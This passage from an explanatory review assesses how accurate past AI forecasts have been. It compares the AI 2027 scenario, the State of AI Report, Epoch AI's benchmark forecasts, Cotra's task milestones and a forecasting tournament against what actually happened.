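*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, was too high on some measures and too low on others. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Naam finds that the scenario's 80% time horizons are 111 times those OpenAI measured in its internal work and 114 times Google's. As with his other ratios, some of that gap probably comes from the difference between test tasks and everyday work.

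Many of the most famous forecasts that were too high did not use a curve. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September and marked four as missed. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, and bold predictions attract attention, so its hit rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

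### Trends that held

Forecasting records look better when they include every prediction, not just the notable failures. The annual State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades all of them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This record doesn't overrepresent failures that attracted attention, but it also doesn't measure how predictable AI is, because the report chooses and grades its own predictions.

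The median one-year forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, which was almost exactly right, and 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks where the best model reached 72.6%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. The backtest by Ho and colleagues from September 2024 was only slightly too low over a similar length of time.

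Most forecasters, Todd included, also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he counts that as correct.

Forecasts of particular tasks fall in between. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's August review of ten such predictions, found that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead, with several systems getting perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Video and logistics were roughly on track, and no AI was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so the average probably overstates how much AI in general exceeded her expectations.

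Who makes the forecast seems to matter less than Todd's ranking implies, at least across a wider range of subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate.
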